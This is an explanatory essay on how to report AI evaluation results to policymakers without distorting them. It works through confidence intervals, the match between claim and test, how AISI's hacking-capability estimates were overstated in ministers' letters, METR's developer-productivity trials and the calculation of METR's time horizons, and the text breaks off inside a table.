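# Reporting AI evaluation findings to policymakers without losing the technical detail

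## What is an AI evaluation finding, and who has to read it?

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what safeguards can stop it from doing. Developers test their own models, independent organisations test them too, and several governments have set up institutes to do the same. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) belongs to NAAIMES, a ten-member international network that completed its first joint guidance for evaluators in 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

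Few of the people who act on an AI evaluation run one themselves. A minister deciding whether to warn businesses about AI-assisted hacking, or a regulator deciding what to require of a telephone network, usually learns the result from a short report written by someone else. The specialists who could tell them whether to believe the result need a longer report.

### From exam questions to experiments on people

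Evaluations that more closely resemble real use tend to cost more. *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations* (Wei, 2025) describes how RAND, an American think tank that runs its own tests of AI and biological risk, arranges the main kinds of evaluation as a ladder.

Multiple-choice benchmarks are the simplest kind of evaluation. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so evaluators can give many systems the same test. GPQA, for example, consists of graduate-level science questions, and a program marks the answers against a key. Open-ended benchmarks remove the answer options, so the model can't pick the right one by luck, but a person or another AI model has to judge its answer. In long-form tasks, the model gets a complex goal and must work through the steps towards it with little or no help. AISI built one called "The Last Ones", which simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network.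 AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it.

Human uplift studies are at the top. These experiments measure how much access to an AI system changes what people can do. Researchers usually assign participants at random to work with or without the system, then compare the two groups.

Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one leaderboard cost about $40,000 for 21,730 runs of AI agents, or under two dollars a run, but a single pass through one demanding benchmark can cost $2,829 with a leading model. Uplift studies also need human participants. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners about 16 such studies, whose samples ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

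The extra money pays for a different kind of test. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, separates tests of whether a model is capable from tests of whether it is useful to someone. A model may recite a laboratory protocol perfectly and still add nothing for a user who could have found it with a search engine.

Realistic studies can still be unreliable. Paskov and colleagues interviewed practitioners who described developers updating a model halfway through a study, and control groups who could easily get access to an AI system of their own. One complained that people conflate how well users do with AI today with how well they would do after a few years' practice. Safety decisions often depend on that later skill, which the experiment doesn't measure.

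The ladder also covers only capability. NAAIMES (2026) also lists propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Evaluators test safeguards too, by trying to break them.

### The parts of a finding

A raw finding from any kind of test has five parts: a system, its settings, a set of tasks, a score and an uncertainty. AISI's April 2026 result on "The Last Ones" has all five. The system was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April. The settings included network access, an explicit instruction to attack, and a budget of 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). The task was the 32-step attack. The score was 3 complete attacks in 10 attempts, with an average of 22 steps per attempt. The result is uncertain because there were only ten attempts, and the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty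 for setting off alarms. AISI therefore wrote that it could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

Changing any one part can change the result. A later version of the same model, under the same name, completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

The statistical part of the uncertainty is the easiest to calculate. Suppose a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Those particular questions are of little interest in themselves. What matters is how the model would do on others like them, and another hundred would have produced a somewhat different score. The Canadian AI Safety Institute uses this case in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the site of Canada's innovation ministry, and gives a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. A confidence interval is a range of values compatible with the data, calculated by a method that captures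 the true value in a stated share of repetitions, here 95 in 100. The Wilson formula, a standard one for proportions, reproduces the Canadian figures:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of correct answers (0.83), n the number of questions (100), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

If a second model scores 87, the same formula gives a range of 79% to 92%, which mostly overlaps with the first model's range. Two ranges can overlap a little even when the gap between the models is real, so a more direct check is to calculate a range for the gap itself. If the models answered separate sets of 100 questions, the second model's four-point lead is compatible with anything from 6 points behind to 14 points ahead, so a headline saying it is better would have very little support. With 1,000 questions each, the same two percentages would mean a lead of roughly 1 to 7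 points. For AISI's 3 attacks in 10 attempts, Wilson's formula gives a range of 11% to 60%.

Adding questions to a test does not help if the test measures the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Students can ace an exam without understanding the subject, as CSET points out, and the exam questions may have been in a model's training data. Speeches by two British technology secretaries show how a claim can go beyond what a test measures. In February 2025, Kyle credited AI models with "PhD-level performance on chemistry and biology question sets" in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. Fourteen months later his successor, Kendall (2026), spoke of models "surpassing PHD level intelligence" in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*. Results on a set of questions can support Kyle's claim,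 but Kendall's also needs an argument that answering such questions amounts to having the intelligence of someone with a doctorate, which the speech did not offer.

### Who reads it

Ministers and legislators have the least time. Wei expects them to spend perhaps a minute on a one-page summary. They use a finding to decide whether a subject deserves their attention, then repeat it in a speech or a committee room. They will also struggle to fill in whatever the summary leaves out. In ChinaTalk's *How Facts Matter for Tech Policymaking*, Jordan Schneider observes that senior policymakers have had decades to form a mental model of the national debt or Medicare, but not of AI. A minister who hears that unemployment fell knows roughly what the statisticians counted, but usually has no idea whether a model's score of 90% is excellent or ordinary. Manheim notes in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating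 AI is Stupid* that even the human score printed beside it may come from experts or from undergraduates.

The adviser who writes the brief has a little more time. *Bridging the Gap on AI Safety Policy*, a post about a competition run by the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, describes a hypothetical official with 15 minutes to read and 48 hours to make a recommendation. The adviser may be the most important reader, because they choose which conditions reach the minister.

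Regulators turn findings into obligations, so they need results that will stand up when a company disputes them. The EU's AI Act builds benchmarks into several provisions, according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025). The paper also warns that evaluators tend to follow existing practice, whether or not it gives decision-makers the information they need.

Specialists read an evaluation finding to check it. When people asked whether Anthropic had exaggerated what Mythos could do, the research group Epoch AI gathered all the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Such checks depend on the technical record: the methods, settings, data, statistics and limitations behind the headline finding.

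RAND's advice for reaching readers who have only a minute covers three areas. *Focus* means testing capabilities that policymakers already care about and can act on, for instance through export controls or the Biological Weapons Convention. *Method* means choosing an evaluation method that is as simple and realistic as the budget allows. *Presentation* means writing an executive summary that a reader can skim in under a minute and giving context for every number. Wei wants each number tied to a concrete account of how harm would happen, a threshold and a possible response. Wei adds that small increases in risk can add up to a large one without anyone reacting, so a report should give the overall level of risk as well as the latest increase.

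This comes from the experience of people who brief governments, not from an experiment. Wei also acknowledges a drawback to the advice on focus, which is that the capability most likely to move a policymaker may not be the most worrying one. France's evaluation institute, INESIA, has an approach that avoids some of this problem. As AISI summarises it, evaluators should settle beforehand what decision the work will inform, for whom, and what result would change the next step.

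### One finding, from the test to the podium

In 2026 a single AISI estimate reached most of these readers. The institute keeps a suite of narrow hacking tasks, each with a figure for how long a human expert would need. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. From a model's successes and failures, it calculates a time horizon, the length of task at which the model would succeed with a given probability, here 80%. It then fits a curve through the best models of each period to estimate how fast the horizon doubles. The estimated doubling time was 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026.

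AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, explains what one such horizon means. In AISI's own testing setup, with 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, so long as the tasks resemble those in the suite. Without the token limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. Only six tasks in the suite last eight hours or more, so the estimates for the strongest models are based on very few results. Findings like these are hard to shorten safely in any report to policymakers, because a shorter text drops conditions that determine what the result means.

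The 8-month estimate first lost detail in AISI's own summary. The headline in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 was "Performance in some areas is doubling every eight months". It used "performance" in place of task length, although the text just below clarified the meaning.

In *AI cyber threats*, a letter to business leaders dated 15 April 2026, two ministers attributed to AISI the assessment that "frontier model capabilities are doubling every 4 months" (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). The letter left out the task length, the success rate and the test suite, though the surrounding sentences made clear that the subject was hacking. It also gave the doubling time as 4 months instead of 4.7, which raises the implied growth in the horizon over a year from about sixfold to eightfold. The ministers may have had a later figure, since Mythos Preview had beaten the February trend, but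 AISI published its explanation of the estimate only after their letter.

By 28 April the claim was also no longer limited to hacking. In the speech that mentioned PhDs, Kendall told a defence think tank that "AI model capabilities" in general were doubling every 4 months, and predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do in hours what takes software engineers weeks. AISI describes its curve as "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". Separate data from the research non-profit METR give the forecast some support, since they imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks, but the speech did not cite them. The press release for the speech, the UK government's *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*, left out the doubling and mentioned the institute only as a national asset. In June, Kendall narrowed the claim in *Liz Kendall's speech to London Tech Week*, saying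 that "some model capabilities" were doubling every four months, which is true but vague.

It also became less clear who had found what as the findings were passed on. In *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*, Jarvis (2026) said that "in testing" Mythos had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems. Jarvis did not name the tester, and a few sentences later praised AISI for testing Mythos. Kendall went further on 28 April, saying that AISI had "tested and verified" Anthropic's claims about novel vulnerabilities. AISI's published evaluation covers hacking exercises and simulated networks, and leaves vulnerability discovery on real-world systems to future work.

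The letters differed even on the size of the advance. Kendall and Jarvis called Mythos "substantially more capable" at cyber offence than any model AISI had assessed before. Six days later, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (Black, 2026), a letter from the communications regulator Ofcom to operators of essential services, called it "incrementally more capable". Each adverb has some support in AISI's text, which reports "continued improvement" on isolated hacking challenges and "significant improvement" on multi-step attacks. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, restored some of the missing context by reporting the ministers' claim alongside the limitations AISI had attached to it.

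The lost conditions probably didn't matter much for the decision at hand. The ministers asked companies to discuss cyber risk at board level and get the basics right, and Ofcom asked operators to follow existing guidance, which is sound advice whether the doubling time is four months or eight. The conditions matter more when planning for a date. From April 2026 to the end of 2027, a 4-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 32 and a 4.7-month one by 19, and neither figure applies to a network with someone defending it.

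## How should a headline conclusion be worded?

A headline conclusion is the one or few sentences that a non-specialist reader will take away and repeat. Kendall's statement that AI model capabilities were doubling every 4 months was one, and it went wrong because AISI had measured something much narrower. In *Validating Claims About AI*, a brief for policymakers published by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) suggest three questions for catching this kind of error: what someone is claiming, what they actually tested, and whether the two match. The brief deals mostly with developers who test a model on something narrow, such as multiple-choice science questions, and then announce something broad, such as "reasoning".

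### Matching the claim to the test

Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish between a criterion, which a test can measure directly, such as accuracy at arithmetic, and a construct, which is abstract, such as intelligence. High scores on standardised maths tests are good evidence that people can use a model as a calculator. High scores on Mathematical Olympiad problems are much weaker evidence that the model reasons like an expert mathematician, because an expert also needs common sense and the ability to adapt. Any statement that a test is valid therefore needs to specify what it is valid for.

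Salaudeen and colleagues use the science benchmark GPQA as their worked example. It has 448 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and experts with PhDs get only 65% of them right. The paper takes three claims that someone might base on a high score and checks five things for each: whether the test covers the relevant cases, whether its results agree with an established standard, whether it measures the intended concept, whether the results carry over to other settings, and what happens when people act on them.

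The narrowest claim is that a model can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. GPQA mostly supports this claim, since experts wrote the questions and the results carry over to other graduate-level assessments. A broader claim, that the model can answer graduate-level questions across specialised sciences, needs more evidence because GPQA leaves out medicine and engineering, and a multiple-choice format may miss deeper analysis. GPQA gives very little support for the broadest claim, that the model has general reasoning abilities. To support it, a developer would have to show that the questions require many kinds of reasoning, compare the scores with other reasoning tests, and find that the skill extends to logic puzzles or philosophy.

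Salaudeen and colleagues describe their own scoring as subjective, and two careful evaluators could disagree about how much a science exam reveals about reasoning. Their verdict also covers only the evidence from one benchmark, GPQA. A model may well reason at graduate level, and other tests may show it, but GPQA results alone don't. The brief recommends that governments require developers to state which claims their evaluations support, and why, before deploying AI in critical areas such as healthcare. Evaluators can do the same voluntarily in the first sentence of a report.

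### What a sound headline contains

A writer can use the three questions to decide what to include before writing the headline. To answer "What did they test?", the headline needs to name the evaluator, the system and the kind of task. Readers will reasonably trust a developer's test of its own product less than an outside institute's, and Jarvis's phrase "in testing" didn't specify which of the two it was.

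A headline conclusion should also state the test conditions. A test may have dozens, but a headline has room for one or two, so it should include those that would most change what the reader does. For an attack on a simulated network, the lack of defenders matters more to a minister than the token budget, although a specialist needs to know both.

A headline conclusion should state a result and what it is compared with, such as the score of the previous model, a human expert, or a novice with a search engine. The comparison is part of the claim, because a model can score far above its predecessor and still far below an expert.

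A headline conclusion needs a range and a limit if its claim is to match the test. The range is usually a confidence interval, but an average can also hide a spread that matters more. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, 2023) gives the example of a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy, but misclassified 34.7% of women with darker skin and 0.8% of men with lighter skin. A police force deciding whether to buy the system would need those two error rates more than the overall accuracy.

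The stated limit should name the false conclusion readers are most likely to draw. "More research is needed" is true of every test, so it doesn't help readers avoid any particular mistake.

The last part, the decision the result bears on, is not among Stanford's three questions. It follows from the French institute's practice of settling in advance which results would change the next step. Naming the decision also shows how precise the headline has to be. A company deciding whether to install security updates doesn't need to know whether a model's lead is 15 points or 25.

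### An invented example

Suppose an institute gives a new model 100 hacking tasks on simulated computers that nobody is defending. The model completes 62, while its predecessor completed 41. The example is invented, but real evaluators face the same choice about how to word their results.

Calling the new model "51% better" is arithmetically correct (62 ÷ 41 = 1.51), but the reader can't tell where the models started. A model that went from 2 tasks to 3 would be "50% better" as well. The figure also depends on counting successes. Failures fell from 59 to 38, a drop of 36%, so a writer could report a smaller number from the same data.

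"21 percentage points more" is plain subtraction, 62 − 41, and it keeps the scale of the test in view. It still makes the lead look exact, so the writer needs a range for the gap. The usual formula is:

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 0.62 and 0.41, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of tasks, both 100. The rest goes as follows:

- Under the root: 0.62 × 0.38/100 + 0.41 × 0.59/100 = 0.002356 + 0.002419 = 0.004775
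- The square root: 0.0691
- Times 1.96: 0.135
- The range: 0.21 ± 0.135, or 7.5 to 34.5 points

Rounded to whole points, that gives "21 points more, plausibly 7 to 35". The new model is very probably better at tasks like these, but the size of the improvement is uncertain by a factor of almost five. The relative figure is just as uncertain. The standard calculation for a ratio gives a range from 14% better to twice as good, and a headline that reports only "51% better" omits that range.

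The formula is meant for scores from independent samples. In this example both models attempted the same 100 tasks, and a task that is easy for one will often be easy for the other. A paired analysis accounts for this by looking only at the tasks where the models' results differ. Suppose both models completed 35 tasks, only the new one completed 27, only the old one completed 6, and neither completed 32. The lead is still 27 − 6 = 21 points, but its range shrinks to about 11 to 31. Pairing usually narrows the range, but would widen it if the models tended to succeed on opposite tasks. The evaluator needs the task-by-task results for a paired analysis, not just the totals.

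Three headlines for the same result might read as follows.

| | Headline | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | New AI model is 51% better at hacking | Successful attacks on real companies will rise by half |
| Fair | New AI model completes 62% of cyber tasks, 21 percentage points more than its predecessor | The tasks were real attacks, and the lead is exactly 21 points |
| Good | On simulated computers with no defenders, a new AI model completed 62 of 100 hacking tasks in the institute's tests, against 41 for its predecessor. On similar tasks its lead is plausibly 7 to 35 points. The tests do not show whether it could break into a defended network. They bear on who should get early access to it. | The model cannot break into a defended network |

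Even the good version can mislead, since people easily hear "does not show that it can" as "shows that it can't". It is also too long for a speech. A minister's office will shorten it, so the institute might as well offer its own short version: "AI model completes 62 of 100 hacks on undefended test computers, up from 41". This leaves out the range and the decision, but it keeps the comparator and makes "undefended" part of the claim.

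### METR's "slowdown"

In July 2025 the research non-profit METR published a result that surprised almost everyone who had tried to predict it. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI tools made programmers faster at their ordinary work. They recruited 16 developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Most had over a decade of experience as software engineers. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

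Each developer listed tasks that needed doing, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid the developers $150 an hour and had them record their screens. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and reported how long each had taken.

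The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Economists whom METR consulted predicted a 39% cut, and machine-learning experts predicted 38%. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). After the study, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

The paper's 19% estimate is a better headline figure than the 34% increase in task time with AI that comes from the simple ratio of average times. By chance, the tasks where AI was allowed were slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% estimate corrects for that.

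Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence for five, including the developers' deep knowledge of their projects and the size of those projects. They found evidence against six and could not settle the other nine. They also listed conclusions that the data do not support.

| Unsupported conclusion | Why the trial does not support it |
|---|---|
| AI tools rarely make developers more productive | Two likely causes of the slowdown, large mature projects and developers who know them well, are absent from much software work. |
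| Future AI will not speed up these developers | More reliable or quicker models could do so, and AI was improving fast. |
| Nobody could get a speed-up from the same models in this setting | Better prompting, or adapting a model to the project, might produce one. |
| AI agents cannot do this kind of work | Early tests showed agents often writing the core of a solution, though they left out documentation or tests. |

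In August 2025, METR (2025) described an alternative headline it had considered for the main graph, "Developers Overestimate Speedup". This had a statistical advantage, because even the low end of the measured range, which is close to no effect, is far from the speed-ups that the developers believed in. METR also expected the overestimation to hold in more settings than the slowdown.

METR still chose to headline the slowdown because it was confident in the measurement and thought that "overestimate" would play down a real effect. It also worried about choosing a headline to fit its own opinions, since many of its researchers believed that AI was advancing quickly and the slowdown was in some tension with its earlier work on the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. This seems the right choice, because an evaluator that quietly plays down awkward results is harder to trust when it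 reports convenient ones, though the headline could have included both findings.

The team then started from "AI Slows Down Developers" and added as much context as it could to the graph's title and subtitle, including the developers' experience, the size and complexity of the projects, and the numbers of people and tasks. The team expected many people to see only the graph, and reasoned that if it didn't supply a short conclusion, someone who knew less about the study would.

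### What the press kept

News coverage kept some of that context. Reuters kept two limits in its headline, *AI slows down some experienced software developers, study finds* (2025), and added in its first sentence that the developers were working in code they knew. Among the coverage that METR's *Progress Report* (2025) lists, Ars Technica kept "open source" in its headline, and TechCrunch wrote only that AI tools may not speed up every developer.

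Other outlets left the limits out of the headline and mentioned them further down. ITPro's *Think AI coding tools are speeding up work?* says in its headline that the tools are "actually slowing developers down", but the article quotes METR's point that better prompting might reverse the result. A page at Bucknell University repeated The Register's similarly general headline, *AI coding tools make developers slower but they think they're faster*, and advised companies to think again before cutting their developer workforce. A trial of 16 specialists using early-2025 tools is weak evidence for a staffing decision, though the advice may be sound.

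Details also changed in retelling. In January 2026 Fortune reran a story from the previous July, *Experienced software developers assumed AI would save them a chunk of time* (Rogelberg, 2026). It reported that the developers had an average of five years of experience, but five years was their average time on one project. It also called AI tools "brand new" to them. Only 44% had used Cursor before, but 93% had used AI models like ChatGPT. An economist whom Fortune interviewed then reasoned from the first error when discussing what the result meant for people with five years' experience.

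A year after the trial, a Chinese headline still presented the finding as a general fact. Sina's *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* (July 2026) translates as "AI coding causes developer efficiency to fall 19%", with no mention of when the trial took place or what kind of developer it studied. The 19% is also slightly wrong as a measure of efficiency. If a task takes 1.19 times as long, a developer does 1 ÷ 1.19 = 0.84 times as much work per hour, a fall of 16%.

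### What the follow-up changed

By then METR had published a second study, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026). The experiment began in August 2025 with newer tools and had 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial, and over 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten returning developers (range 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 new recruits (range 15% less to 9% more), so both ranges include no effect.

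The bigger problem was that some developers and tasks had dropped out. More developers now refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks where AI was not allowed. Others ran AI agents in the background while working on something else, so they could no longer say how long a task had taken.

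METR (2026) thought AI was probably speeding up developers by early 2026, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for how much. It thought the true speed-up was likely larger than its estimates, because the people and tasks missing from its data were probably those that AI helped most.

People soon misquoted this study as well. In April 2026, Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, warned readers about posts claiming that METR had found an 18% productivity boost. The number came from ten people, and METR had said it was unreliable. The follow-up's title may have contributed, because it announces a change of experiment design and gives no result. METR had predicted in 2025 that other people would supply a short conclusion if a study lacked one, as happened here. A title such as "Our early-2025 slowdown probably no longer holds, but we can't say by how much" would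 have been harder to turn into 18%, and might have reached some of the people still quoting the 19%.

METR has since tried other methods. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked people separately how much AI had increased their speed and the value of what they produced. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot in which every participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

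That figure could easily be misread in a headline too. All the participants had AI, so 1.8 is the advantage of a newer model over an older one. It doesn't show how much faster people work with AI than without it. The 2025 trial measured that, so the two numbers don't belong on one trend line.

"Productivity" needs the same care. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed data from 718 companies and found that AI assistants and agents both raised coding productivity, but that the companies' software output rose less than those gains would suggest. With agents, code reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision. "AI makes programmers faster" and "AI makes companies produce more software" are therefore separate claims, and a headline should make clear which one the evidence supports.

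### Do caveats always disappear?

A limit stated in the headline claim is more likely to survive than one in a footnote, which is one reason to word the claim carefully even if this history might suggest that someone will strip the caveats anyway. An editor has to delete words to shorten "AI slows experienced open-source developers" to "AI slows developers", but a caveat on page 12 is lost when people simply repeat the headline.

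METR's experience gives this some support. Its earlier paper on task length discussed the limits of the result in detail, but many readers still thought the trend applied to every kind of task. METR later wished it had been clearer in the accompanying blog post, which is partly why it put so much context into the 2025 graph. Of the seven press headlines discussed above, those from Reuters, Ars Technica, TechCrunch and Fortune kept some limit on which developers the finding applied to. None of the seven mentioned that better prompting might have changed the result, a caveat METR left in the body of the paper.

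But METR also put a date in the paper's title, "Early-2025 AI", and none of the seven headlines kept it. The omission hardly mattered in July 2025, because readers would assume that a new study was about current tools. It mattered a great deal when Fortune reran its story six months later, and more when Sina published its version a year on. AISI's headline about performance doubling "in some areas" also included a limit, but the ministers' later letter left it out.

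This evidence is suggestive at best. Seven headlines are not a proper sample, and METR didn't release the same result under two titles to compare the coverage. Headlines may also have kept some limits for another reason. "Experienced" makes the story more surprising, so a journalist has good reason to keep it, whereas "early-2025" only makes it sound old. Caveats don't always disappear from coverage either, since ITPro included METR's in the body of its article.

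An evaluator still loses little by including a limit in the headline, provided it is the right one. Each added qualifier makes the sentence longer and easier to cut, so a headline can protect perhaps two. For METR's trial, the best candidates were the date, because it would matter more every month, and the developers' familiarity with their own code, because most programming isn't like that. "In early 2025, AI tools slowed down programmers working on code they knew well" includes both in 14 words. Someone could still cut the date, but the rest would at least describe the right programmers.

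## Can one number carry a finding?

British ministers wrote that AI capabilities were doubling every four months, using AISI's number without saying what it counted. People have treated METR's time horizon, the best-known statistic of this kind, in much the same way. METR usually quotes the length of task at which a model would succeed half the time, whereas AISI's hacking estimates use an 80% success rate. METR published its first horizons in March 2025. Since then, its own staff, outside statisticians and several hostile essayists have criticized the calculation in detail, so there is now a good deal of evidence about how much one number can convey.

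### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) started with 170 tasks. METR later enlarged the suite to 228, which take a person anywhere from a second to 30 hours. Most involve software, such as writing a function or training a small AI model to sort data into categories.

METR first measures how long each task takes people by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt it. About four people usually attempt each task, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis by two statisticians at Berkeley. METR leaves out the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which means multiplying the *n* successful times together and taking the *n*th root. If one engineer needs one hour and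 another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. For 29% of the tasks METR has no usable times and relies on an expert's estimate.

The model then attempts each task, typically eight times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. For tasks that produce a score, METR sets a pass mark based on human results. On the eight-hour research tasks, for example, the pass mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

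Models pass fewer tasks as the human time gets longer. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to this decline. A modelling note that Alexander Barry wrote for METR in March 2026 gives the formula in logarithms, but it is equivalent to:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. A computer finds the h and β that best fit the passes and fails. When t equals h, the formula gives 1/(1 + 1), or one half, which is why h is the 50% point. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate:

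p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes, or 289 minutes. Suppose that β is 0.8, a value chosen only for illustration. The 80% horizon works out as follows:

- 1/0.8 − 1 = 0.25
- 1/β = 1/0.8 = 1.25
- 0.25^1.25 = 0.177
- 289 × 0.177 = 51 minutes

An evaluator could therefore truthfully report either "almost five hours" or "under an hour" for the same model on the same tests. The second figure also depends heavily on the slope. With a β of 1 it would be 72 minutes, and with 0.6 only 29. The whole curve is more informative than any point on it:

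| Time a skilled person needs | Predicted success rate (h = 289 minutes, β = 0.8) |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 51 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 28% |

Finally, METR plots each leading model's horizon against its release date, on a scale where every doubling of the horizon takes up the same height. The points fall close to a straight line, and its slope gives the doubling time. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated this at about seven months. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) puts it at about four months, using METR's newer data.

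### Why the number caught on

Unlike most benchmark scores, a time horizon expresses a model's ability in a unit that people already understand. Nguyen and Fithian call this "capability anchoring" and contrast it with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The index draws on much more evidence, but it is harder to interpret because its points don't correspond to anything familiar.

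The steady trend also helped, because a reader can understand "doubles every seven months" without knowing what a logistic curve is, and can work out roughly where the line goes next. The New York Times compared the chart to Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher, compared it to the Keeling Curve, the record of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere that helped make climate change a political issue. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the chart also helped prompt the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders to call for slower AI development.

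Nguyen and Fithian point out that both comparisons are weak because Moore's law and the Keeling Curve plot physical quantities, while a time horizon is a statistical estimate that depends on which tasks METR chose, whom it timed and which curve it fitted. Readers are less likely to ask about these choices because the unit is so familiar.

### Almost five hours of what?

In January 2026 Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, wrote a post for METR about what the time horizon doesn't mean. His METR colleague Sydney Von Arx had the same worry, and told MIT Technology Review that people were "reading too much into the graph". The journalist Derek Thompson quotes the remark in an essay on myths about the chart.

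A five-hour horizon means that a model can do work that would take a person five hours, not that it can work alone for five hours. When a model solves a task, it usually finishes much faster than a person would.

It also doesn't mean that a manager can hand over any job shorter than five hours. In the worked example, the model fails one in five 51-minute tasks. Whether that matters depends on who checks the result. A commenter on Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* argues that a 50% success rate is transformative for a researcher who reviews everything and keeps the good half, but a disaster when the output goes directly to a customer. Kwa notes that some jobs need a success rate of 98% or more before they are worth automating. METR can't measure horizons at that level, because a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, and METR has only 228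 tasks altogether. The formula still gives a 99% horizon of 56 seconds in the worked example, but there is almost no evidence for that figure.

Horizons also vary between kinds of work. When METR applied the method to other kinds of work, it found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where the model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. A minister who hears that "AI can now do five-hour tasks" may think of a caseworker's or a nurse's work, which METR's number doesn't measure.

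Kwa adds that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work AI can take over. A more capable model may need help half as often, but it will probably fail in more complicated ways that take people longer to fix. Very long horizons are also hard to define. None of METR's tasks involves interacting with a person, so it is unclear whether a model with a "three-year horizon" could do a three-year job alone or would need regular feedback from a manager.

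Many readers also overestimate how precise the number is. METR's estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes had a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was nearer 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are a little more reliable, because models tend to struggle with the same tasks. Even so, Kwa saw little reason to care whether a new model was 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. An evaluator who had to give policymakers this one result would do better to write "somewhere between two and twenty hours", which is less quotable but would stop people from ranking models by differences of a few minutes.

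### How far the estimate moves

The uncertainty grew as the models improved. METR estimated the 50% horizon of the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than twice the length of the longest task METR has. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives three reasons in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*: the best models now pass nearly everything in the suite, the suite has few very long tasks, and the human times for those tasks are more often guesses.

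Cotra still found the rough estimate useful for checking her own forecast. In January she had predicted that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. She didn't take the 12-hour estimate in early March literally, but it made her forecast look much too conservative.

Barry's modelling note tests how much the result depends on METR's own choices. It followed the discovery of a mistake. METR's software had included a penalty that made every fitted curve slightly too flat, and removing it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Barry then tried other changes that a reasonable analyst might have made, with these effects on recent models:

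| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
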